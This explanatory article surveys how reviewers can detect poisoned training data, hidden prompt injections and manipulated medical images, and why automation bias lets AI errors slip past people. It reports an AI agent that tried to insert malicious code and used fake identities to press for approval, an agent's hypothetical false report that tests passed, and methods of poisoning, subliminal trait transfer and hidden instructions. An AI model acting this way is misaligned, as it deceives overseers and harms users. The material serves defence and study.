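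Provenance also makes sampling much more efficient. Many teams could quarantine data from new sources, keeping it apart from the rest until someone has checked it. If all 250 planted documents are in a quarantined batch of 100,000, reading about 1,200 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, and takes 20 hours instead of 2,000.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Quarantining the data gives the defender time to use this advantage. If the team discovers after training that a source was bad, good records show which models were trained on it.

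However, an attacker can work through a source that reviewers already trust. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images with captions. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired web addresses that the collection listed. To catch this, a team would have to treat an address with a new owner as a new source and send its data back to quarantine.

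Sites where anyone can contribute are also difficult to check. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, was trained on that text, which let users get around its safety rules in 2025. The website hosting the code was well known and legitimate, so a reviewer would have needed to check the individual contributor.

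AI agents may not be suspicious enough to check so many sources for tampering. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) found that agents very rarely recognised poisoned scientific datasets they came across while doing research. When the agents noticed strange statistics or incorrect metadata, they attributed them to mistakes in method. Some even credited a dataset with signs of trustworthiness it did not have. Agents built specifically to look for tampering might do better.

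### Comparing data with a trusted set

People can also check a small set of data thoroughly and have a program compare everything else with it. But some of these programs fail if the trusted set contains even one bad item. Zeng's team tested a detector that relies on 100 trusted images. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned images in the collection when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

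Reviewers would struggle to assemble a set free of poisoned images by eye if the attacker had used altered images with correct labels. If 1% of a collection is poisoned, a random set of 100 images has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. If reviewers had first found and removed one in seven of the poisoned images, the chance would still be about 58%.

Other methods are less fragile. One, which trains models to cope with wrong labels, lost only about nine percentage points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 trusted images were mislabelled.

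A program may also be able to choose the trusted set. Zeng and colleagues built one that splits a dataset in two so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. The idea is that poisoned data differ statistically from clean data, even when people can't see the difference. In their tests, the program selected sets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks.

Han and colleagues instead use a small set that includes both confirmed clean and confirmed poisoned images. Their program compares each remaining image with those in the set and gives the most weight to the most similar ones. In one group of tests, the attacker had poisoned 500 of 50,000 images to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. The program found at least 480 of the 500 in every test and discarded less than 2% of the data.

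This is a good reason to keep confirmed bad examples instead of deleting them. They are hard to get, since an expert has to confirm each one and can't do so just by looking at it. Investigating where the data came from might provide some, for example if a contributor admits to tampering.

Some automatic methods need no trusted set. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that, in one test, one such program found all 235 poisoned images among 4,708 small chest X-rays, with no false alarms. A stricter rule, which flagged an image only if two methods agreed, found 145. But 5% of these images were poisoned, which is 2,000 times the share in the example of 250 documents among 10 million. The program looks for groups of images that a model processes in an unusual way, and a much smaller group would probably be harder to find.

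### Data that look harmless

Sometimes a reviewer could read every item and still find nothing. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025. Their basic experiment works like this:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the "teacher", to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and throw away any answer that contains anything else.
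3. They train a second model, the "student", on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

A reviewer checking the training data would see only lists such as "654, 823, 571, 298, 436". A preference for owls is harmless, but Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that a student can also inherit misalignment, a tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

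How strongly a student model acquires its teacher's trait depends on how developers use the data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model instructed to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when they used a common method that trains only a small add-on to the model. With 500,000 lists, the trait transferred strongly under both methods. A team could therefore run a trial with one method, find nothing wrong, and then pass on the trait by training on the same data with another. Feng and colleagues recommend that anyone auditing AI-generated data consider how developers will use it.

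The effect is strongest when the teacher and the student started out as the same model, so it helps to know where the data came from. Reviewers can't learn anything from the numbers themselves, but they can find out which model produced the lists and what instructions it had, and they can reject data from a model that nobody has examined.

Reading the data may be more useful in phantom transfer, a related effect involving ordinary written answers. The teacher is told to favour, for example, the United Kingdom, and filters remove every answer that refers to it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that a wide range of filters failed to remove the bias reliably, even when given information about it. But Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and language models could often find traces of the preference by reading the data. These findings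 may be compatible, since someone who reads many slightly slanted answers could notice the slant without knowing which answers to delete. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases* also identified the topics of hidden biases by comparing a dataset's language with that of a clean one.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the trained model instead. They train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, find the change that all the copies share, and then exaggerate it. The exaggerated model starts mentioning the favourite animal in answers about other subjects, where a person can easily notice it. A person has to interpret the result, because the method always finds some shared change, even when there is no hidden trait. So far, they have tested it only on preferences for animals.

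### When the reviewer is the source of bad data

The people who label and check data can also introduce errors. In *Analyzing a human-in-the-loop's decisions for the detection of data poisoning*, Carley and Price (2021) count a reviewer's mistakes as data poisoning even if they are unintentional. This is broader than the usual meaning, but a model learns from accidental errors as well as deliberate ones. They propose tracking how long a reviewer takes over each answer or type of object, and how consistent the answers are. They chose a public set of flower photographs for this work.

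A labeler's speed and consistency are both easy to measure. If a radiologist usually spends 20 seconds on a scan but labels 200 scans in ten minutes one evening, someone should check those 200 again. A team can measure consistency by showing the radiologist some of the same scans a few weeks later and comparing the two sets of labels.

Neither signal proves that anything is wrong. Easy scans take less time, and a careful person may give different answers about the same borderline case. The signals are also better at catching carelessness than malice. Someone who deliberately labels every small bleed as normal could take the usual time over each scan and be consistent.

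A second labeller has a better chance of catching that person. Suppose someone deliberately mislabels 20 scans out of 1,000, and a colleague who cannot see the first labels relabels 100 at random. By the sampling formula, there is about an 87% chance that the 100 include at least one of the 20. Honest labellers disagree too, so the team should look at the direction of the errors. Honest mistakes will often include both missed bleeds and normal scans labelled as bleeds, whereas the deliberate errors here would all be bleeds labelled as normal. The sample would include only about two of these on average, so the team might have to relabel more of that person's work to see a pattern. Second labelling will not detect altered images with correct labels, because both people will choose the correct label.

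Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose staff could include attackers. The provenance record should therefore show who labelled each item. If a team stops trusting a labeller, it can find everything that person worked on and keep it out of the next training run until someone has rechecked it.

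## Checking the data a system is given in use

One altered scan given to a finished model could change a patient's treatment, while one wrong label among the thousands of scans used to train it may have little effect. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) lists reasons someone might alter a scan, including committing insurance fraud, sabotaging research, and frightening a political candidate into withdrawing.

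Reading a random sample can expose a poisoned training set, but once a tool is in use, a sample leaves most patients' scans unchecked. The radiologist who already reads each scan is best placed to check it. How much the radiologist can notice depends largely on whether the manipulation fools the tool, the radiologist, or both.

### Who the manipulation fools

Some manipulated inputs are obvious to a person. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patch stuck onto an image, which usually looks out of place. The paper also suggests that radiologists would notice if someone replaced an image entirely, because the new image would not match the patient's notes and earlier images.

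A reviewer can also spot crude cut-and-paste edits. Mirsky and colleagues used a program to paste real tumours into ten healthy lung scans, and mixed these with ten scans of patients who had cancer. A radiologist who was looking for fakes identified all ten. The pasted tumours cut through airways and had a different grain from the tissue around them. But the radiologist took about two hours to review the 20 scans and called three of the real cancers fake.

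Other inputs fool only the machine. An attacker can change an image's pixels so that a model gives a different answer but a person sees no difference. Researchers call such changes adversarial noise. A document can also contain text that software reads but that does not appear on the page.

Manipulated inputs are hardest to catch when the attacker changes the medical content itself, for example by adding or removing a tumour, well enough to fool both the software and the radiologist.

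An input can move from one group to another if the reviewer looks at it in a different form, for example by reading the text the software extracted instead of the printed page.

### Comparing the image with the result

According to Zhou and colleagues, adversarial noise changes the model's answer but not the visible anatomy, so an expert may easily notice that the answer doesn't fit the image.

Suppose someone adds noise to a head scan with a large bleed, and the bleeding detector reports "no findings". The radiologist cannot see the noise but can still see the bleed, which contradicts the report. Neither the scan nor the report would show signs of tampering on its own, so a reviewer needs to see them together.

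Zhou and colleagues argued this but did not test it. It probably holds when the bleed is large and the radiologist has time to look. The argument is weaker for a tiny bleed that the radiologist might have missed anyway, and people tend to follow a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. For some tools, the comparison is hardly possible, since nobody can look at the Clalit model's 48 inputs and see how likely a patient is to need hospital care.

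The comparison also gives little evidence of the cause of a mismatch. The Poitiers bleeding detector was wrong on about 8% of scans without any tampering, so a radiologist who saw a mismatch would reasonably assume an ordinary error and correct the report. That protects the patient but leaves any attacker free to continue. To investigate the cause, someone could fetch the original file from the scanner and run the tool on it again. If the answer changes, the file may have changed on its way to the tool.

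### Text that the reader does not see

The same comparison works for documents that people give to AI assistants. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth, invisible one that the experimenters had added to the page. Two assistants, Claude and Codex, prepared answer sheets for the quiz, and both solved all six problems correctly. A teacher who checked only the mathematics would have found no fault, but comparing the answer sheets with the printed quiz would have revealed the extra answer.

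*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that job applicants hid instructions in résumés to deceive screening software, and that similar instructions later appeared in scientific manuscripts.

A reviewer can sometimes detect hidden instructions from the way a document looks. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports on a Connecticut lawsuit in which a litigant without a lawyer filed documents containing nearly invisible instructions for AI systems to side with the litigant. Someone at the court noticed that the filings had more white space than the litigant's earlier ones, looked more closely and found the instructions.

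The instructions had no effect because the court did not use AI to process documents. The litigant called them an "audit" of the court's systems. The judge still imposed sanctions, writing that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote".

White space is a lucky clue, and most hidden instructions leave nothing to notice. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,400 instructions aimed at AI systems. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser never displays. Counting those that were on the page but concealed, a person could not have seen 87% of them. Only 236, or 1.5%, were visible when the team opened the pages. (The team could no longer find most of the rest.)

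They are also rare. The main search found them on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The true number is probably higher, because the team searched for known phrases and would have missed instructions in unusual wording.

A reviewer who finds hidden text still has to work out what it is for. Khodayari and colleagues' search produced about 31,200 matches, which they reviewed using automated grouping and two human readers, discarding about half. Some of the discarded matches were tutorials or news articles about the subject. Many of the genuine instructions came from website owners trying to stop AI companies from copying their content.

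So far, the danger from such text seems limited but real. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing these instructions, the models followed them in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). They explicitly flagged the instructions in 838 (16%), so readers cannot rely on the assistant to warn them. In Howard's test, the assistants detected something odd in the document but still solved the hidden problem.

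Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found fraudulent emails designed to manipulate both the person and the AI assistant reading them. Someone who doubts such an email should not seek a second opinion from an assistant that has read it.

Making the text visible would not fully solve the problem. In a user study reported in *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026), none of the 15 people reviewing project documents flagged the planted, visible instructions as suspicious. The study was small, but readers have little reason to question an instruction that looks like a normal part of a document.

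Software can do the first part of the comparison. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes an earlier detector that looks for differences between what a person sees in a document and what a model receives. A reviewer could then read only the differences. Many will be harmless, such as picture descriptions for blind readers, but a paragraph addressed to an AI system would stand out.

### Three tests of radiologists

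When an altered image fools the model as well, the model's result matches the image, so comparing the two no longer helps. The radiologist has to recognise the fake from the image alone. Three studies have tested whether radiologists can do this, using increasingly accessible ways of making fakes.

Mirsky and colleagues trained software on 888 public lung scans to add or remove signs of cancer. It replaced a small cube of each scan with generated tissue that fitted the surroundings. Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience then diagnosed 80 complete scans without being told that 60 had been altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had a tumour added and judged 94% of those whose scans had cancer removed to be healthy, and a prize-winning cancer detection model did no better.

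These mistakes could have done serious harm. The radiologists agreed that a third of the inserted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed some follow-up. One radiologist noticed odd noise where a tumour had been, but none reported anything else unusual. They were looking for tumours, and people who concentrate on one task can miss something obvious that is unrelated to it.

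The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with inserted cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed, though these percentages are rough because there were so few scans. The warning helped much more with inserted cancers, presumably because an inserted tumour gives the radiologist something to examine, while a removed one leaves only normal-looking tissue. The radiologists also called a significant number of genuine findings fake.

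Zhou and colleagues tested whether five breast radiologists could spot altered mammograms. Their software added cancerous-looking tissue to normal images and removed it from images of cancer. A diagnostic model misclassified 69% of the altered images whose originals it had classified correctly. The radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and caught between 29% and 71% of the altered ones.

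Next came a training session. Each radiologist studied 100 sets of images, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them. They then judged 440 new images, again half of them altered:

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Altered images caught before training | After | Real images recognised before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
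| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

Only the third radiologist clearly improved. The second caught more altered images but also rejected 51% of the real ones, up from 35%, and so had mainly become more suspicious of all images. The least experienced radiologist got worse at catching altered images. Zhou and colleagues still consider training worthwhile, and a better course might work, since this one showed the radiologists images without any explanation.

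Suspicion caused errors even before the radiologists had seen a fake. In an earlier session, they judged 100 mammograms without knowing that all were real, and three of the five radiologists called at least 40% of them fake.

Both of these teams had to train their own software on medical images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, needed only ordinary commercial image generators from OpenAI and Google. They gave the generators the age, sex and findings from 320 real patients' reports and asked for matching chest X-rays. In half of the cases, they also supplied a normal X-ray from another person of the same sex and similar age, and the generator added the disease to that X-ray.

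Four radiologists, with four to 20 years of experience, judged the 320 real X-rays and 1,280 fakes one at a time. They caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real X-rays. They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those built from a real X-ray. Wang and colleagues think the latter are harder to spot because the real X-ray supplies believable anatomy, contrast and noise, so the generator has to add only the disease.

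The radiologists often disagreed about which images were fake. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance, they scored 0.31 for fakes made from text and 0.13 for those made from a real X-ray. Of the 320 fakes that OpenAI's generator made from real X-rays, one radiologist caught 146 and another caught 15. If a hospital relied on visual checks, its protection would therefore vary greatly with who was working that day.

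Each radiologist then looked again at the fakes they had missed that were built from real X-rays. This time, each fake appeared next to a real X-ray of the same disease, and the radiologist had to say which was which. With this comparison, they chose correctly 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's images and 84.4% for Google's, where guessing would give 50%.

In a hospital, the natural comparison would be an earlier X-ray of the same patient. This should help detect a fake based on someone else's body, but it may not help much when patients alter their own normal X-rays to support a false claim, since the ribs and heart would match. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of fraud but did not test it.

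The three studies used different images and asked different questions, so they do not show a trend in how well radiologists do. Their conditions also differed from hospital work. The radiologists in the last two studies knew they were judging whether images were real, which should have helped them. But they lacked patients' full records and saw images that the researchers had reduced or cropped.

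RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) gives an idea of how much it matters whether reviewers know that fakes are present. Seventeen radiologists in six countries first rated the quality of a set of X-rays, half of which came from ChatGPT. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that the set included fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly. On a second set, which included chest X-rays from a specialised medical generator, they averaged 70%, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

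The fakes in that study often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures. Radiologists can learn these signs, but a newer generator may not produce them, and a fake made from a real X-ray may lack them too because it starts with real anatomy. Radiologists' years in practice did not correlate with their accuracy.

Like radiologists, other people often misjudge manipulated images. *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations* (Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 300 people judging manipulated images outside medicine gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time. With AI-written text, they were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Detection software generally did better than people, but it caught only 47% of images with a pasted-in part.

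### If one image in a thousand is fake

In Wang's study, 80% of the images were fake, and when a radiologist called an image fake, it really was fake 96% of the time. A hospital would see far fewer fakes. Suppose that one X-ray in 1,000 is fake and that radiologists keep the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. Among a million X-rays, they would get these results:

| | Radiologist calls it fake | Radiologist calls it real | Total |
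|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Real | 75,924 | 923,076 | 999,000 |
| Total | 76,374 | 923,626 | 1,000,000 |

They would raise about 170 false alarms for each fake they caught. For fakes built from a real X-ray, they would raise about 220.

A hospital that takes 500 X-rays a day would have about 38 false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to investigate, staff would spend more than six hours a day on them. They would catch a fake every four or five days and miss more than half of the fakes. The assumed rate of one fake in 1,000 may also be far too high. If one X-ray in 100,000 were fake, there would be about 17,000 false alarms for each fake caught.

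Zhou and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for catching more attacks, because the extra checks might not cost much. That could be true where fakes are common, but given these figures, the tradeoff is hard to defend for every patient.

Asking a second radiologist to confirm each alarm would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the two made mistakes independently, they would both flag only about 0.6% of real images, but they would also catch only 20% of fakes, leaving about 28 false alarms for each fake caught. For half of all alarms to be right, a single radiologist with the same sensitivity could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 real images.

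The false-positive rate would probably be lower in practice, because radiologists who rarely see fakes would not suspect as many as one image in 13. They would probably also detect a smaller share of the fakes, as did the radiologists who did not know what RSNA's study was about.

Visual inspection makes more sense for images that someone already has a reason to doubt. If one in 20 X-rays attached to disputed insurance claims were fake, the same radiologists would raise only about three false alarms for each fake they caught, which is few enough for an insurer to investigate.

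### Signed images

A hospital can also check whether an image has changed since the scanner made it. This does not require anyone to recognise a fake. With a digital signature, it works like this:

1. The scanner calculates a checksum from the finished image.
2. It uses a secret key, stored in the scanner, to turn the checksum into a signature.
3. The image and its signature travel together to the hospital's archive.
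4. When a radiologist opens the image, the viewing program recalculates the checksum and uses a matching public key to check the signature.

As with a plain checksum, any change to the image makes the signature check fail. An attacker who could replace the checksum could simply calculate a new one for the altered image, but producing a valid signature requires the secret key.

Signatures would expose adversarial noise as well as inserted tumours, if the attacker altered the image after the scanner signed it. Mirsky and colleagues call signatures the best way to detect their attack. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has a place for them, and some suppliers of image archives offered the feature in 2019, but the team had never seen it in use. One supplier with over 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not even encrypt images sent over their networks, because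 this was "not common practice".

Both Wang's study and RSNA's release still recommended signatures in 2026, which suggests that hospitals do not yet use them routinely. The signature RSNA recommends would also identify the technologist who took the image, so an investigator would know whom to ask.

A signature system could do better than visual inspection even if some genuine images failed its check. Suppose that 2% of a hospital's genuine X-rays arrive without a valid signature, because they come from old machines or a program has legitimately converted the file. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, staff would have to trace about 20 genuine ones to find it. Radiologists looking for fakes by eye would wrongly flag about 76 and would probably miss the fake. The 2% is invented, and the figure could be much higher at a hospital that gets many images from outside.

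Where a scan is signed matters because a signature can reveal only changes made between signing and checking. In a test at a working hospital, Mirsky's team secretly connected a device to a CT scanner's network link and altered scans as they passed through. A signature made inside the scanner would have exposed the changes, but an archive that signed scans on arrival would have put a valid signature on the altered versions. Malicious software in the radiologist's viewing program could also change the picture after the signature was checked.

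A valid digital signature on a medical scan shows which device signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The scan could still be blurred or show the wrong patient, and a radiologist or technologist has to catch those errors.

Signatures are also little help against a dishonest source. The Connecticut litigant wrote the filings, so a signature on them would have been valid even though they contained hidden instructions. A patient who brings in a fake X-ray on a disc may have no signature for it, but many honest patients with old images won't have one either. When an X-ray is unsigned, the hospital can contact the clinic that supposedly took it or, if the result would lead to surgery, take a new one.

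## Recognising a wrong output

An AI system can produce a wrong result even from a genuine scan with a valid signature. The reviewer therefore has to judge the result itself, usually by comparing it with other evidence. Such evidence often exists, but people sometimes accept a machine's wrong answer even with contrary evidence in front of them.

### Evidence against a result

A result may contradict the input, as when a tool reports "no findings" for a scan with a visible bleed. Reviewers can also check text by comparing the output with the input. If a program summarises a patient's letter and lists penicillin among the medicines, a nurse who opens the letter may find that the patient is allergic to penicillin. To catch the error, the nurse needs the original letter and time to read it.

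A result can also contradict facts that were not in the input. A doctor may see symptoms that do not fit the tool's answer, and a benefits officer may know that the employer named in an automated fraud alert closed two years ago.

A reviewer can also compare an output with the patient's earlier results. If a tool reported a large bleed yesterday and none today, it was probably wrong on one of those days, unless a surgeon has removed the blood. The reviewer still has to work out which result was wrong. Comparing results will not reveal an error that the tool repeats every day.

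Finally, the reviewer can check the output with a second method, such as a blood test, a different program or their own reading of the scan. This helps only if the two methods make different mistakes. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people had already made the same mistake on their own. Two programs trained on the same poisoned data might share even more of their mistakes.

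### When the reviewer sees only the system's own account

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a payroll program, and the agent reports that it changed one line and that all 40 tests passed. If the programmer sees only this message, two of the checks are impossible, because the programmer cannot compare the message with the code or rerun the tests as a second method.

The other two checks might still work. The programmer may know that the project has only 25 tests, or may have an earlier message with a different number. But a false report that is plausible and consistent would pass.

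Reviewers are more likely to recognise a wrong output if they can see the work itself. In its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 test it ran in which an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for approval. A human maintainer caught the change and refused it.

Many systems add an explanation or a confidence score to their answers, but these come from the same system and may contain the same error. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they used predictions from a systematically biased model. When they also saw the model's explanations, their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Kokje's team showed some people the AI's similarity score for the two faces,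 and this did not improve their decisions either. Explanations written by language models may carry an extra risk, since *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation can make weak reasoning seem more credible.

An explanation is more useful when it directs the reviewer to something they can check. If the bleeding detector marks the area that triggered its alert, a radiologist can look there for blood. This helps the radiologist catch false alarms but not missed bleeds, because the tool marks nothing when it misses one.

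### Following a tool that is right 95% of the time

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's answer when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

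This definition includes two kinds of error. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, such as a bleed that the detector missed. In a commission error, they act on a wrong answer, for example by treating a patient for a bleed that isn't there.

Following a machine is often sensible. Suppose a tool classifies 95% of 1,000 scans correctly, and a doctor working alone would classify 85% correctly. A doctor who always follows the tool gets 950 scans right, while one who ignores it gets 850. Always following the tool is therefore better for patients, but a doctor who does this as a reviewer catches none of the tool's 50 errors.

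When the doctor and the tool disagree, the tool is usually right. If they make mistakes independently, only the tool will be right on about 143 scans, and only the doctor on about 43. The tool is therefore right in 77% of disagreements, so a doctor with no other evidence has good reason to accept the tool's answer.

The answer changes if the evidence in a particular scan is clearer. This table assumes that the tool is right 95% of the time on every kind of scan:

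| Kind of scan | Doctor's accuracy alone | Disagreements per 1,000 scans | Share in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 85% | 185 | 23% |
| Fairly clear | 95% | 95 | 50% |
| Obvious | 99% | 59 | 84% |

It is reasonable for a reviewer to defer to the tool over a faint shadow, but deferring to it over a large, obvious bleed is automation bias, even though the tool has the same record in both cases. That record also covers only past performance. If the hospital has since changed its scanners, or someone has tampered with the tool, it may now be right much less often than 95% of the time.

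A doctor who wants to improve on the tool has to correct more errors than they introduce. This is difficult because the tool gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. A doctor who corrects half of the tool's errors gets 25 more scans right in every 1,000, but loses the whole gain by overriding 2.6% of the tool's right answers.

### Other reasons for missing an error

People can also trust a good tool too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, so ignoring correct advice is also a failure by this standard.

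In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound examinations, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without help, their misdiagnosis rate for severe narrowing was 20.6%. An AI tool gave every severe case a high probability, but that rate fell only slightly when the cardiologists used it.

Lack of skill is a different problem, because an unskilled doctor would make the same mistake without the tool. Researchers can separate the two by having the same people judge the same cases with and without the tool. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026) did this with doctors who classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With a language model's help, junior doctors made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of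 their 800 readings, or 4.1%, were right without the model and wrong with it. The doctors had been able to reach the right answer in those cases on their own, although some of the changes may reflect how people vary when they judge ambiguous cases twice.

Skill seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

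A reviewer may also miss an error through inattention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* uses the term "complacency" for cases where an operator checks a machine less often than they should and misses a failure as a result. Complacency is more likely when a system is highly reliable. Repetition can also wear down a reviewer's attention.

Automation bias can affect even people who check a tool's advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) notes that people who look up drug references more often make fewer commission errors. But it also cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice after opening information that was enough to show the advice was wrong. A hospital's records could therefore show that a radiologist opened a scan, but not that the radiologist compared it with the tool's answer.

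Making the tool more accurate does not solve this. Lyell and colleagues point out that highly accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias, so people are less able to notice the errors that remain.

### A failing AI for heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether physicians would notice an AI going wrong. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation, but had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

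Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds.

With the AI's help, participants were right on 81.5% of the first ten recordings and 58.3% of the last ten. Since the AI was wrong on all of the last ten, they must have accepted its wrong answer about 42% of the time. Their own ability had not declined. In the group that answered first, the accuracy of those initial answers did not change significantly over the experiment.

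Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

An observer who knew the right answers would have had strong evidence by the twentieth recording that something was wrong with the tool. A tool that is right 96% of the time would get four or more wrong out of ten only about once in 2,300 sets. But the participants did not learn the right answers as they went along. A physician who is right 80% of the time when working alone would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings, four of the next ten, five of the third ten and eight of the last. Anyone who kept count would notice the increase, but any single disagreement could be the physician's own mistake.

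Many of them may have taken it that way. Participants in the group that answered first became less confident in their initial answers, even though these were as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. They recommend that hospitals and developers, who can track many cases at once, share the job of detecting such failures.

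Answering first did not help. On the last ten recordings, participants who had answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This difference is hard to interpret because in that part of the experiment the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They meant the mismatch as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it may have confused participants.

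The experiment probably makes the task harder than it is in practice, because participants could not examine a patient or ask a colleague. It probably also makes the task easier, because a real fault might be much more gradual, a real physician would be busier, and an attacker who damaged a tool would presumably avoid making it wrong every time.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

The heart-sound study gave participants no outcomes to learn from. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians received outcomes but still followed a wrong AI.

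The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease with an invented drug. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

The first experiment had 105 physicians and a useful drug. Of the patients who received it, 70% recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. The second had 118 physicians and a useless drug, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100:

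| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels made them look correct. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients. But the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

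That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, where recovery rates were the same whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated a useless drug as moderately effective. People tend to overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway, so the AI is not responsible for all of this. The gap of about 20 points between the two groups, which differed only in their labels, shows its contribution more clearly.

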